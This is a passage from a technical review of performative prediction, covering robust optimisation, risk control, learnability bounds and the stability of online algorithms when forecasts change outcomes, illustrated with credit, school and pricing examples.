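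A second experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which matters more when large losses are rare. Only 6.4% of these records were delinquent, and each delinquency had a random cost between 0 and 1. A shift in the overall average could come entirely from the worst tenth, so the margin has to be ten times g, or 2.05 when g is 0.205. With 10,000 records per round, every run ended inside the target range of 0.13 to 0.25.

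Li and colleagues could calculate g because they had chosen the response themselves. A real lender has to set τ from what it knows about the applicants. After each step it can compare the loss it predicted with the loss that followed, but this doesn't rule out a jump in the response at the next threshold. Each round also requires new outcomes, and borrowers can take years to default. If the lender has too few records for the precision it wants, the procedure returns λ_safe. Human reviewers then have to handle almost every application, and their mistakes don't count towards the loss.

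### Planning for the worst response

Developers who can't run a series of trial deployments can assume a response to the predictor and optimise for it, but the assumption will be somewhat wrong. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) draws a ball around the assumed response and chooses the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst response in the ball. If the ball contains the true response, the model's expected loss after deployment cannot exceed this worst-case loss. The small-feedback bound has the same structure, with the passive distribution at the centre of a W1 ball of radius κ‖a‖.

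The radius of the ball limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of an alternative response from the assumed one. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probability under the alternative response and under the assumed one, with outcomes drawn from the alternative. Developers can find the worst case without searching every distribution in the ball, by minimising a formula that has one extra variable and gives exponentially more weight to larger losses.

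A version of their simplest example has a company choose how much of a product to sell. Selling a quantity *x* is assumed to bring an average price of 1 − x, with normal variation around it and a standard deviation of 1. A KL radius of 0.02 allows the average price to be up to 0.2 lower than that:

| Plan | Quantity sold | Revenue if the assumption is right | Revenue in the worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
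| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Robust | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The robust plan costs the company 0.01 if the assumption is right and gains it 0.01 in the worst case.

Choosing the radius is the hard part. Developers can list the responses they find plausible and use the smallest ball that contains them all. If they have a small sample from the setting they care about, they can try several radii and keep the one whose model does best on that sample. Sometimes a simple fact limits the radius. For example, if a minority makes up at least 20% of a population, the KL divergence of its data from the population's is at most ln 5, about 1.6. Xue and Sun warn that a radius chosen this way may be too cautious.

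One credit simulation assumed a sensitivity of 0.5, while the true value could lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Small and moderate robustness radii gave a lower worst-case loss than ordinary optimisation, but large radii gave a higher one. If the assumed response is exactly right, ordinary optimisation gives the lowest possible loss, so adding robustness cannot lower it and may raise it. In another simulation, where 80% of people belonged to a majority group, more robustness narrowed the difference in loss between the groups but raised the average loss.

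A KL ball also excludes some very mild errors. KL divergence, like the chi-squared distance, is infinite if people's actual response produces outcomes that have zero probability under the assumed response, however small the W1 distance between the two outcome distributions.

### Wasserstein balls around current data

*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2026) use Wasserstein balls, which can include outcomes absent from the data. Both methods centre the ball on data collected under the current model and redraw it at each retraining. The ball therefore protects mainly against small or noisy samples, while retraining deals with people's response to the model.

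For a class of losses that includes log loss, Jia and colleagues show that planning for the worst case in such a ball amounts to adding a penalty on large parameters. A wider ball means a larger penalty, which adds some amount ρ to the loss's strong convexity γ. Retraining then converges if ε < (γ + ρ)/β, where β is the smoothness of the loss. Like the large penalties discussed earlier, a wide ball can make retraining converge but worsen the forecasts.

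Wang and colleagues penalize an imagined adversary for moving records to increase the loss, instead of limiting the moves to a radius. The penalty is a coefficient times the squared distance each record moves. With squared error and a coefficient of 2, the adversary moves an outcome that is 4 minutes from the forecast to 8 minutes away, which raises the squared error from 16 to 64 and incurs a penalty of 2 × 4² = 32. A lower coefficient permits larger moves, as a larger radius would. At a coefficient of 1 or less, moving further always raises the loss by more than the penalty, so there is no worst case if the range of outcomes is unlimited. The convergence proofs require a coefficient high enough to rule this out, which limits how much robustness developers can ask for. The proofs also require ε to be small enough, so they don't help a developer who has no idea how sensitive people are to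 the forecast.

Both groups simulated the familiar credit problem. Jia and colleagues trained on 200 records, tested on about 3,600 and repeated this 50 times. Robust training had little advantage when ε was small and a consistent advantage when ε was large, though retraining still diverged if ε was too large. Wang and colleagues found that, after deployment, ordinary training was more accurate at ε = 0 and robust training was more accurate at the positive values they tried. Before applicants responded, the robust models became less accurate as ε rose.

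The Wasserstein version's accuracy after deployment increased with ε. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the robust classifier changing applicants' features in a way that made the two groups easier to separate. If they are right, part of the gain came from changing the data, which may or may not benefit the applicants.

### The cost of not knowing the response

Robust planning can't make up for not knowing how outcomes respond to forecasts. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) study yes-or-no outcomes whose probabilities change linearly after a forecast. If the original probability of "yes" was *p*, it becomes a₁p + a₂ after a forecast of "yes" and a₃p + a₄ after a forecast of "no". Developers who know these four numbers can estimate any predictor's deployed error rate from old records alone. They can then still learn any class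 of predictors that they could learn if forecasts didn't affect outcomes.

Now suppose they know only an interval for each of the four numbers, and the lengths of the intervals add up to u. With unlimited old data, they can use the midpoints to find a predictor whose error rate is within u of the best available. Kirev and colleagues also prove that for every learning algorithm there is a case in which, with probability at least one half, its error rate is at least u/4 above the best.

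More old data wouldn't help. Suppose a school has to make a single forecast, "yes" or "no", for all its students. A forecast of "no" makes each student's chance of "yes" 50%, while a forecast of "yes" makes it either 40% or 60%, and the school can't tell which. Its uncertainty, u, is 0.2.

| Forecast for everyone | Error rate if "yes" makes the chance 40% | Error rate if it makes the chance 60% |
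| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" | 60% | 40% |
| "No" | 50% | 50% |

The old records are the same in both cases, so either choice could be 10 percentage points worse than the other. Trying the "yes" forecast on some students would help show which choice is better.

Retraining may not settle even when the response is fully known. In one simulation, Kirev and colleagues set the four numbers to 0.8, 0, 0.48 and 0.52. Someone with an original chance of 50% then has a 40% chance after a "yes" and a 76% chance after a "no", so either forecast is more likely to be wrong than right. Retraining alternated between two classifiers. Minimising the deployed error directly avoided the problem because it required no retraining.

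### Stability when the response jumps

Some outcomes jump when a forecast changes from "no" to "yes". If a tiny change in the model can switch the forecast, no finite elasticity bound ε holds. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools in Wisconsin, where students just below a cutoff for extra help are much more likely to graduate than those just above it. Such problems may have no performatively stable model, meaning one that is best for the data its own deployment produces.

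Farina and Perdomo avoid this problem by letting developers choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. In the school example, each student receives a forecast from one randomly chosen model and responds to that forecast.

The result uses online algorithms, which update a model after every new record. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. For a no-regret algorithm, regret grows more slowly than T, even if an adversary picks each record after seeing the current model. People who respond to the model can't be worse than such an adversary, so the guarantee holds without assuming anything about how they respond.

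The theorem guarantees that an equal mixture of the T models is stable to within the regret divided by T, on average over the records drawn. The proof splits the mixture's disadvantage against any fixed model into two parts. The first is the disadvantage on the records that appeared, which the regret bounds. The second is due to chance in which records appeared, and it averages to zero because each record is drawn at random from the data that the current model produces.

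An example that Farina and Perdomo take from earlier work has a model that forecasts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 if it is higher. With squared loss, retraining on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on all past outcomes makes each forecast their average:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
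| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average squared error over these eight rounds is 0.49, while a constant forecast of 0.5 would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes. The difference of 0.24 is below the theorem's limit of 0.38. After 1,000 rounds the limit is about 0.008.

That fast rate requires a strongly convex loss. For losses that are only convex, the limit after T rounds of gradient descent is 1.5GD/√T, where G is the steepest slope of the loss in the parameters and D is the largest distance between two models. With G = 2 and D = 1, as in the example, the limit is about 0.095 after 1,000 rounds. For linear models with squared or log loss, another algorithm achieves a rate close to the fast one. Farina and Perdomo extend the theorem to several organisations that deploy models at once and to populations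 that remember earlier models. The standard no-regret algorithms need convex losses, so these rates don't cover most neural networks.

Randomising also makes the computation easier. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, when outcomes respond too strongly for the retraining theorem to apply, finding a single stable model can be as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. But rules may prevent a lender from randomising, as they may with randomised experiments.

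### What stability leaves open

Stability doesn't limit the feedback gap. In the earlier coin-toss example, a constant forecast of 50% was stable even though deployment had made the outcomes much harder to predict. The same can happen with a mixture of models.

A stable forecast can also be accurate and harmful. In the earlier bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% were both self-consistent, so both are stable under squared loss. Developers who retrain until the model stops changing could end up with either. The definition of stability compares models only on the data that the current forecasts produce, so it doesn't count the savings that a different forecast would have protected.

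### What each approach requires

Every method here that bounds the deployed loss requires a limit on how much people respond, given as a margin, a radius or a set of intervals. Farina and Perdomo's guarantee requires no such limit, but it does not bound the loss.

| Source | What developers must know | What they need from deployment | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | A limit on how fast losses shift with the threshold, and a threshold with zero loss | Fresh records after every step | Every deployed threshold has an expected loss of at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ |
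| Xue and Sun | An assumed response and a radius that covers the true one | Nothing, or a small sample to set the radius | The deployed loss is at most the worst-case loss in the ball |
| Jia and colleagues; Wang and colleagues | That ε is small enough, and a radius or price | New data at each retraining | Retraining converges to a stable robust model |
| Kirev and colleagues | A linear response, with intervals of total length u | Nothing | With enough old data, the error rate is within u of the best |
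| Farina and Perdomo | Nothing about the response, but a bounded loss and a no-regret algorithm | One record from each of many models | The mixture of models is nearly stable |
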